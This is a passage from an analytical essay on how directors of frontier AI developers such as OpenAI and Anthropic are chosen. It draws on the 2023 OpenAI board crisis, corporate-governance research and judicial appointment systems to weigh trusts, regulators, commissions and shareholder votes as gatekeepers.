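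The four directors signed the dismissal on November 16 and made Murati interim chief executive. They needed her to explain the decision to the staff, but Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her complaints had contributed to it. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours that weekend, many about whether he could return.

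Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, then offered to hire every employee. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, with Murati's name first among the signatures. The offer made this threat far more credible, since the staff could go together and carry on the same work.

Not everyone who signed was loyal to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a news report carried by Sarkari Forms. Many employees also owned shares, and the crisis had put a planned sale of them in doubt. Sutskever signed too, and voted to reinstate Altman because he thought the company might otherwise collapse; he testified that "it was a Hail Mary," Piedmont Exedra reported.

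### Who picked the new directors

Altman demanded that the directors who had dismissed him resign. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed.

While he was negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible replacement directors with Microsoft's executives by text. GeekWire published the names after the texts became public as a trial exhibit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected to two candidates because they had ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

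Altman eventually proposed "bret, larry summers, adam as the board and me as ceo", meaning Bret Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Those three became the board. Altman had also suggested that Taylor handle the investigation into the events behind the dismissal. Farrow and Marantz report that when the board had considered Taylor for a seat earlier, McCauley had worried about his deference to Altman.

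An outside law firm investigated, but it reported its findings to directors who held their seats because of the settlement. In March 2024, those directors "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders (Fortune, 2024), and Altman rejoined the board.

Altman did not get everything he wanted. He spent almost four months off the board, D'Angelo kept a seat, and the departing directors secured the investigation as a condition of leaving. He accepted Summers grudgingly, and Microsoft's president thought Summers too mercurial. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored those views. Altman therefore did not fully control the choice of directors, but a chief executive whom the board has just dismissed would not normally have any say in choosing its next members.

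Altman's supporters can also argue that the staff corrected a bad decision. According to Quartz (2026), Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the board had barely explained it. Hundreds of employees couldn't judge the decision because they hadn't heard the reasons for it. The directors could have prepared a fuller explanation and an interim chief executive willing to defend the decision. Better preparation might have changed the result, but it wouldn't have removed the underlying problem that the staff could destroy the company's value by leaving and the directors couldn't stop them.

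OpenAI's structure made the pressure more effective. The board chose its own members, so the directors being pressed to resign also had to appoint their successors, and they bargained over both at once. If Anthropic's staff forced out four directors whom the trust had elected, the trustees would still choose the replacements. Dario Amodei would then have to persuade a second group, who don't work with him every week and whose jobs wouldn't be at risk if the staff left. OpenAI's Foundation offers less of this protection, since most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

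### Boards chosen under a sitting chief executive

Most managers never need a revolt, because they can influence appointments as seats become vacant. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) compared companies whose chief executive was involved in choosing directors with companies whose chief executive was not. Chief executives counted as involved if they sat on the nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. Companies with involved chief executives appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. When they did appoint an independent director, their share price reacted less favorably, which suggests that investors doubted the director's independence.

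American stock exchanges have since tightened their rules on nominations, but chief executives can still propose people informally. In *Searching For Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023) tried to find out who had recommended the new independent director in 20,746 appointments at listed American companies from 2010 onwards. Companies have had to disclose who recommended each nominee since 2003, yet the researchers could find the source for only 5,330 appointments, about a quarter. Search firms had recommended 44% of those, sitting independent directors 30%, and the chief executive or other executives about 20%.

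Shareholders later cast more votes against directors recommended by chief executives than against those recommended by independent directors. The chief executives' picks had not attracted unusual opposition on other boards, so they don't seem to have been especially friendly to management before they arrived. Being chosen by the chief executive may have made them friendlier.

Hiring a search firm doesn't fully solve this. About a quarter of the directors whom search firms recommended already had a direct connection to someone on the board. In 70% of those cases, or roughly 18% of all the firms' recommendations, the connection was to the chief executive.

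*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures how "co-option", the fraction of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office, affects oversight. Among companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms, co-option averaged 0.47 from 1996 to 2010, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

They then asked how strongly poor share performance raised the chance that a chief executive would lose the job. On their estimates, when a company's shares did 10 percentage points worse relative to the market, the chance of dismissal rose by:

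- about 13% on a board with average co-option;
- about 5% on a board one standard deviation above average;
- about 1% on a board made up entirely of directors who joined under the chief executive.

These are proportional increases in a small risk, since only about 2.5% of chief executives in the sample lost their jobs each year. Pay and capital spending also rose with co-option. The share of formally independent directors made little difference to any of these results. This raises doubts about California's agreement with OpenAI, which relies on a majority of independent directors.

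The study has weaknesses. Coles and colleagues couldn't observe dismissals directly, so they counted any chief executive who left before 60 as dismissed. A successful chief executive may also stay long enough to see most of the board replaced. The researchers adjusted for time in office, and also looked at companies that had to add independent directors after the exchanges changed their rules in 2002. The new rules made those companies' boards more co-opted regardless of how good their managers were, and the pattern broadly held.

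Seven of the nine directors on OpenAI's company board, all except Altman and D'Angelo, first joined an OpenAI board after Altman became chief executive. That gives a co-option score of 0.78, almost exactly one standard deviation above the study's average. But the score assumes that the chief executive influenced each appointment, so it doesn't show whether a gatekeeper chose independently. Anthropic would also score very high, because Dario Amodei has led the company since it began. Reed Hastings would count as his appointee even though the trust elected him. Whether that is fair depends on how much Anthropic's executives influence the trustees.

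### Denmark's foundation-owned companies

Companies can do well even when only a small circle of people chooses their overseers. Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. These foundations have no owners, and many of their boards choose their own successors. The companies' success suggests that such boards don't inevitably end up serving management, since that should make the companies do badly.

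Insiders don't appear to end up choosing their own overseers. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, who studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, noted earlier findings that such companies were on average as profitable as those with ordinary investors. Thomsen and other colleagues later found that foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often. The lower turnover could mean that the foundations were patient or that the managers were hard to remove.

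Hansmann and Thomsen found that these companies performed better where the foundation kept more distance from the company, based on a combined measure of their separation. This supports foundation control in general but not the nearly identical boards that OpenAI has chosen. It is also evidence about profits. A brewer that drifts from its purpose will usually lose customers or money, and its foundation will notice, but an AI developer could neglect safety for years while its profits rose.

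A foundation that controls a company can remove its board and still choose a former insider to lead the new one, as happened at Novo Nordisk. In October 2025 the company's foundation, which controls about 77% of the votes, pressed for a bigger change than the directors would accept, and the chair and six other directors left. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also chaired the foundation and had been the company's chief executive until 2016.

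### When trustees choose trustees

Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Sitting trustees have chosen the later members, which Morley and colleagues compare to how a hospital's directors are appointed. The trustees make these choices "in consultation with the company", as Anthropic put it when Ben Bernanke joined in 2026. Anthropic hasn't explained whether that consultation means a courtesy call or a shortlist.

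The trustees' legal duty and reputations give some protection against their gradually siding with management, and they are paid only for their time. But none of this gives outsiders a way to correct a trust that has come to share the executives' view of the company.

A self-perpetuating body of trustees could come to defer to management without anyone planning it. Suppose each new trustee has a 30% chance of being someone who usually defers to management. After all five seats have changed hands, the chance that at least three trustees are deferential is about 16%. Those three would be a majority and could fill every later vacancy with people like themselves, leaving the body no internal way to regain its independence. The 30% is invented, but the danger doesn't depend on the exact figure.

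Term limits alone wouldn't change that 16%. They would force out long-serving trustees who had grown close to the executives, but the remaining trustees would still choose the replacements. Faster turnover might also make trustees depend more on the company to explain its own history. Anthropic's trustees already serve one-year terms, which let a majority decline to renew a colleague who asks too many questions. A single term of, say, six years would protect dissenters better.

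Outside appointment would do more. If an independent body chose two of the five trustees and always picked people who would challenge management, deferential trustees would form a majority only if they filled all three of the other seats. In the same example, the chance of that falls to 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The Carlsberg Foundation goes further, since the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the foundation's board from among the academy's members.

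It is hard to find a body that knows enough about AI and doesn't depend on the industry for money. A national academy might qualify, though many of its computer scientists could have ties to developers. Letting an outside body make appointments also gives politicians or donors another institution to pressure. Having it fill two of the trust's seats would be a reasonable compromise, because those two members could see the trust's discussions and object publicly but couldn't take over the trust.

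### From trustee to executive

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026. He had been a justice of California's Supreme Court and was leading the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

Cuéllar now reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Reuters. She is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, as the company's registration statement confirms. He therefore went from helping to choose the directors who oversee her to working for her. During his seven months as a trustee, the trust announced or made at least one appointment, that of Vas Narasimhan, who joined the board in April.

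There is a good case that the move was harmless. Cuéllar had one vote in five, resigned from the trust, and was clearly qualified for a job dealing with governments. Anthropic announced the change openly and said the trust would choose his successor under its normal process. There is no evidence that he went easy on the company as a trustee. He may also bring the trust's concerns into meetings that trustees never attend, and a rule against such moves would deprive Anthropic of some of the people who understand its mission best.

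The more serious worry is about the remaining trustees, who know that Anthropic may hire one of them, probably for far more than a trustee earns. Anthropic calls its trustees financially disinterested because they own no shares, but that description leaves out the value of a future job. A trustee who hoped for one would have a reason to avoid quarrels with the executives, perhaps without realizing it. Even trustees with no such hopes would find it harder to convince outsiders of their independence.

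How much this matters in Cuéllar's case depends partly on when the job talks began. If they began after his last important decision as a trustee, or if he stepped aside from the trust's work as soon as they began, the conflict was small. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give either date. Starting in May, the trust was also trying to fill Jay Kreps's board seat. If Cuéllar was discussing a job at the time, he was helping to choose a director who would oversee his future boss.

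A waiting period would reduce the temptation. American law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or a top finance executive worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Anthropic could bar trustees from taking paid work at the company for a year or two after they leave, and require them to report any approach about such work immediately. Some good candidates might refuse those terms, but trustees are supposed to have other careers, so most would give up very little.

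### Whether a regulator is exempt

A licensing regulator has better defenses against some of these pressures. Its officials' jobs don't depend on a developer's staff, so the threat of a mass resignation would put much less pressure on them than it put on OpenAI's board. They can demand documents under penalty of law. A developer's managers can't rewrite a statute themselves, though they can lobby for a weaker one, and Anthropic has already circulated its own draft bill in Congress.

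Job offers are probably a bigger problem for regulators than for trustees. A trustee often has a distinguished career to return to, but a young official who knows enough about AI to question a nominee could earn several times as much at the nominee's company.

Research on officials who leave for the private sector is divided. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners, who, like officials vetting directors, approve or reject individual applications. They found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might hire them. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict. This suggests that banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is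 more valuable when enforcement is strict, rather than to reward them for leniency.

Vetting directors looks more like examining patents than like supervising a bank. One official might handle most of a nominee's file, only a few companies would ever apply, and each would be an attractive employer. The regulator could have two officials decide each case and bar them for two years from working for any developer they had dealt with. It would have to pay them enough to accept the ban, because the ban is most likely to deter the few people who could judge a nominee's knowledge of AI.

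## One nominee before each gatekeeper, and ways to combine them

This section compares the five gatekeepers by having each judge the same invented nominee, a former senior Treasury official who now runs a large bank. The nominee has no technical training and owns no shares in the developer. The bank pays the developer $300 million a year for its AI models, and one of the bank's managers has emailed the developer to ask for early access to its next model.

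David Vélez and Robin Vince, the bank chiefs who joined both OpenAI boards in July 2026, are the closest real cases. The contract figure and the email are fictional, and nothing suggests that either man's company sent such a request. The email is a good test because it is relevant to the banker's independence but isn't in any public record.

### What each gatekeeper would find out

| Gatekeeper | What it would see | What it could ask | Grounds for refusing | What it would have to explain |
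| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders of a listed company | A short biography, other board seats, and dealings large enough to disclose | Questions at investor meetings, which the company can decline to answer | Any | Nothing |
| Anthropic's trust | Whatever the banker and the company provide | Anything in an interview; company records, with exceptions | Any that fits the trust's purpose | Nothing in public |
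| OpenAI's Foundation | The same, plus what its directors know from the company's board | Anything | Any that fits the mission | Nothing in public |
| Licensing regulator | A questionnaire, references and contracts | Anything relevant, under penalty of law | Those in the statute, including too little evidence | Its reasons, to the banker and to a court |
| Company under self-certification | Its own files and the banker's answers | Anything | Any | The facts and its reasons, in public |

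Shareholders would probably elect the banker without hearing about the email. If the developer has $40 billion in revenue, the bank's payments equal 0.75% of that revenue, far below the 5% limit in Nasdaq's independence test. Investors would be more likely to worry that a sitting chief executive has too little time, but that worry wouldn't affect the result if a founder controls the vote.

Anthropic's trustees could ask the banker what the bank wants from the company, but the banker, as chief executive, may not know what a manager wrote. They could also ask Anthropic, but it may withhold confidential customer information. Because the bank is a customer, Anthropic has the best excuse to withhold the records that matter most. The trustees could ask the bank to consent to disclosure, and look for another nominee if it refused.

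They would not have to tell the public any of this. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic published praise from Daniela Amodei, one of the executives he would oversee.

OpenAI's Foundation would know much more, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board and could ask the sales team. They might also want the banker's experience of finance. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interpreted the appointments of Vélez and Vince as preparation for selling shares to the public. If that is right, their experience of finance was a large part of their appeal, and a board with the same aim might treat our banker's customer tie as a minor drawback. The Foundation has used a more demanding standard at least once. When it appointed Paul Christiano, it said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".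 A former Treasury official might meet that standard, but outsiders would have to take the Foundation's word for it.

A regulator has the best chance of finding the email, since it could demand all correspondence between the bank and the developer about unreleased models. It could then approve the banker on condition that they take no part in deciding when to release a model the bank is waiting for. But release decisions are among the most important safety decisions a board makes, and a director who can't take part in them is of little use on a safety committee, so the regulator might do better to reject the banker. The banker's time at the Treasury adds a political risk, because officials might favor a former colleague or block someone who served the other party.

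Under self-certification, the company already has the email in its files. The committee chair who signs the certificate would have a reason to look for it, but searching the sales team's inbox may go beyond "reasonable inquiries". A chair who found the email would have to publish it only if the law covered requests for favors as well as signed contracts.

The five gatekeepers probably wouldn't reject the banker just for lacking technical training, since other directors may understand AI. Anthropic's trustees choose four directors and can balance their expertise. Shareholders usually vote on each nominee separately. A regulator can point out that a board has no AI researcher but can't appoint one.

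### When a second gatekeeper helps

If each gatekeeper misses something, using two seems natural. Suppose 20% of nominees are unfit, and a gatekeeper stops 60% of the unfit ones and 10% of the fit ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any gatekeeper's error rates for AI directors.

If 80 of 100 nominees are fit, and one gatekeeper passes 72 of them along with 8 of the 20 unfit nominees, then 10% of those who pass are unfit. If a second gatekeeper has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it passes 64.8 of the 72 and 3.2 of the 8. The unfit share falls to 3.2 ÷ 68, or about 4.7%, but only 81% of the fit nominees pass both gatekeepers.

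| Arrangement | Unfit share of those who pass | Fit nominees who pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gatekeeper | 10% | 90% |
| Two, with independent errors | 4.7% | 81% |
| Two, where the second copies the first half the time | 7.6% | 85.5% |
| Two, with identical errors | 10% | 90% |
| Two, with independent errors, each stopping only 30% of the unfit | 13.1% | 81% |

The second gatekeeper is less efficient than the first because a larger share of the nominees it sees are fit. The first stops 12 unfit nominees and 8 fit ones, while the second stops 4.8 unfit nominees and 7.2 fit ones, or three fit for every two unfit. Adding the second is still worthwhile if an unfit director does more than one and a half times as much harm as the loss of a fit one. This seems likely for a company that could cause a catastrophe, unless fit candidates are so scarce that the seat stays empty.

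Both gatekeepers will make the same mistake if they rely on the same information, as when the trustees and a regulator both read the banker's résumé and neither sees the email. A second gatekeeper helps most when it can get different documents or has different reasons to care about the answer.

In the last row of the table, each gatekeeper is careless because it expects the other to catch problems. Together they pass a larger share of unfit people than one careful gatekeeper, and reject more of the fit ones.

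### A trust selects and a regulator can veto

In this combination, a mission trust would look for directors and judge their character, while a regulator checked a short list of matters such as conflicts of interest, false answers and too many other jobs. If this narrower check stopped 30% of the unfit people the trust had passed but only 2% of the fit ones, the unfit share of approved nominees would fall from 10% to 7.4%, and 88% of fit nominees would still get through. A second full review would catch more unfit people, but it would also give officials more grounds for rejecting someone they disliked.

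British law on choosing judges has a veto of this kind. An independent commission selects a candidate and sends the name to the Lord Chancellor, the government's justice minister. According to *Section 90*, an official note on the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, the minister can accept the person, reject them, or ask the commission to reconsider. The minister can reject only once and ask for reconsideration only once, so they can't keep refusing names until a favorite appears.

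The *Constitutional Reform Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* set out the minister's grounds for objecting in *Section 74*, a similar note on more senior judges. The minister may reject only a person they consider unsuitable. They may ask the selectors to reconsider if there is too little evidence that the person is suitable, or evidence that someone else would be better. Either way, they must give written reasons. After a rejection the selectors must choose someone else, but after a request to reconsider they may confirm their choice.

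A regulator with these powers could return our banker's nomination to the trustees because it hadn't seen the bank's contract. The trustees could then obtain the contract and either resubmit the nomination or find someone else. The regulator would have made them vet the nominee more carefully without choosing the director itself.

However, the grounds are broader than they look. The legislation on the head of the tribunals, *Part 4 Judicial appointments and discipline* (2012), lets the Lord Chancellor reject a person who is unsuitable "in the Lord Chancellor's opinion". An American official with the same power could reject a political opponent as unsuitable. A law for AI directors should instead list factual grounds for rejection that a judge could check.

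A government asked to clear another body's nominees may rarely refuse. In India, a small group of senior judges, called the collegium, recommends new judges to the government. The government cleared 96 percent of the names recommended during one chief justice's six months, according to Supreme Court Observer's *The Union Government cleared 96 percent names recommended by CJI Gavai-led Collegium* (2025). It may have agreed with nearly every choice, or the judges may have avoided names it would dislike. Anthropic's trustees could likewise avoid nominees Washington would dislike, and a veto would then affect their choices without being used.

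The company's insiders could also defeat this combination by weakening the trust. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trustees, they could take over the selection of directors, leaving only the regulator's narrow check. The law could prevent this by requiring the regulator's consent to any change in the trust's powers.

If the regulator used both of its powers on one vacancy, it would carry out three reviews. These would take 114 days in total at the median pace of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, or 339 days at the European Central Bank's average pace, and the trustees would need more time to find replacements. The trust would also lose candidates who didn't want officials to examine their finances.

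### A commission supplies the shortlist

An appointments commission is a standing body that searches for candidates, assesses them and recommends the best. England and Wales have used one for judges for 20 years. Before that, a single minister chose almost all judges. For AI developers, a commission could draw up a shortlist for each vacancy, and the company, its trust or its parent would choose from it.

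The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes a commission with a lay chair and 15 other commissioners. Five of the 15 are lay members, and most of the rest are judges and lawyers. Councils of judges choose three of the judicial members, and the others are chosen through open competition. By law, the commission must select people only on merit, and they must be of good character.

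The British commission sends the minister one name, so the minister can't pick the weakest of several candidates. On our earlier numbers, a person who has passed one gatekeeper has a 10% chance of being unfit. If a developer's executives want an unfit director and can recognize one, a shortlist of three gives them a 27% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³), and a shortlist of five gives them a 41% chance. A conscientious company could use the same freedom to pick someone who suits its board, so the length of the list should depend on how far the commission trusts whoever makes the final choice.

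For leadership posts, the commission aims to make a recommendation 14 to 22 weeks after applications close, and all ten such exercises in 2025–26 met that target. The vacancy on Anthropic's board had lasted almost 20 weeks by early October, so a commission for AI developers would not necessarily be slower than the trustees. It could also vet people in advance and keep a list of them for expected vacancies, as the existing commission did with 88 of the 381 people it selected for the courts in 2025–26.

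The British commission spent £11.65 million and made 917 selections, or about £12,700 each. An AI commission would fill far fewer seats, so each would cost more, but a developer could easily afford the fee.

Finding candidates would be harder. The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Completed selection exercises for the 2026-27 financial year* (2026) records 194 applications for 45 part-time posts in a property tribunal. The commission recommended only 33 people, apparently because it would rather leave posts empty than fill them with weaker candidates. Two senior circuit judge posts attracted just five applicants. Few people can oversee a frontier developer, and some of the best would never enter a competition they might lose. Our banker might accept a private invitation but probably wouldn't apply.

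A commission also has to decide what to do with private criticism of candidates. The British one asks senior judges about some candidates. Katie Thomas, a district judge who had applied for promotion, challenged how it handled their comments. Old Square Chambers' *Court of Appeal hands down judgment in R(Thomas) v Judicial Appointments Commission* explains that the commission had acted unlawfully by withholding negative material from candidates except in exceptional circumstances. The commission also had to tell applicants what kinds of people it might consult.

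The AI industry is small enough that a commission would depend on similar conversations. If an old colleague told it that our banker had buried a damaging report at the Treasury, the banker should have a chance to answer, though some colleagues would then say less. Britain also has an ombudsman for candidates whose applications the judicial appointments commission mishandles. The Judicial Appointments and Conduct Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025-26* lists an apology, reconsideration and compensation among the remedies it can recommend.

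Whoever chooses the commissioners could defeat the arrangement. The British commission's chair left at the end of 2025, and the government had to run the search for a successor again. On May 22, 2026, the Lord Chancellor, David Lammy, named Lynne Berry as his preferred candidate in a letter published as the Justice Committee's *Correspondence from The Rt Hon David Lammy MP* (2026). He proposed an initial term of 18 months. A minister therefore chose the head of a body that limits ministers' power, though there is no sign that he chose her for political reasons. A chair on a short term may also soon need a minister's support to stay.

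Developers could also gain influence by supplying the commission's experts. Judges and lawyers fill many of the British seats, and an AI commission would similarly draw on AI researchers with friends, former employers or shares in the industry. British law bars judges from some of the chair's duties in senior appointments, so lay commissioners took over those duties while there was no chair. An AI commission could likewise reserve final decisions for members with no ties to a developer.

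### An attorney general gets notice of each appointment

OpenAI's Foundation has to give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of the state, but it can appoint a director without notice. The easiest combination to introduce would extend the notice requirement to appointments. The Foundation would still choose directors, and the Attorney General would have 21 days to examine each choice.

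The memorandum with the California Attorney General already has rules that would make such a notice useful. A notice must include all the material facts, and it doesn't count as filed if it leaves out required information. The Attorney General can also ask for more. If these rules applied to our banker, the Foundation would have to describe the $300 million contract before the 21 days could begin. The Foundation should also disclose the email if anyone at OpenAI had connected it with the appointment. OpenAI and the state would also need to extend the clause on expert reviews, which the Foundation pays for, to cover directors.

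Delaware's right to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", as Delaware News words it, is too vague for this purpose. Replacing most of the board might qualify, but appointing one banker to it probably wouldn't.

The Foundation could get around this combination by waiting 21 days and going ahead. An attorney general can object or threaten to sue, but notice alone doesn't block a nominee, so it doesn't add a second gatekeeper to our example. It may still make the first gatekeeper more careful, since directors who have to describe a conflict of interest to a law enforcement office are likely to ask more about it. That would depend on the office reading the notices, and an attorney general who was busy or wanted OpenAI's goodwill might not read them.

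Giving three weeks' notice would be a small burden. Most new directors could use the time to arrange their other commitments, and only candidates who feared a leak would have much reason to withdraw. But the idea suits OpenAI better than its competitors, because Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable agreement and a legislature would have to require them to give notice.

### A certificate and a shareholder vote

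Under the remaining combination, a developer would certify each nominee, with a penalty for false statements, and shareholders would then vote. Shareholders would learn about our banker's contract with the developer, the board's reasons for accepting it and the name of the person who signed the certificate. They could reject the banker without proving that the certificate was false.

But most shareholders would base their vote on the certificate. If the committee chair never found the email, the voters wouldn't know about it either, so the two checks would mostly fail in the same cases. Independent research by investors, proxy advisers or journalists would help, as it did at Yahoo.

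The shareholders' interests also differ from the public's. Some shareholders might see the banker's position as an advantage, because a director who runs a large customer could help the developer sell to other banks.

Controlling founders could defeat this combination with their votes at Meta and SpaceX, and at Anthropic for the seats the trust doesn't fill. A law could deal with this by also requiring a majority of the other shareholders' votes. John Elkann probably fell short of that at Meta in May 2026, so he would probably have lost his seat under such a law.

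Shareholders do not currently vote on the seats filled by Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation. Giving them a vote would partly defeat the purpose of taking those seats away from investors.

The vote need not delay an appointment. Boards commonly fill vacancies between annual meetings, so our banker might serve for most of a year before shareholders voted. If the law required the vote first, the company would have to call a special meeting or leave the seat empty until the next annual meeting.

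Some candidates would refuse to have their business ties published, and those who run large companies have the most to publish. Liability could also make committees prefer candidates with conventional careers, because it is much easier to certify that someone has run a bank for ten years than that a little-known researcher has the judgment to stop a launch.
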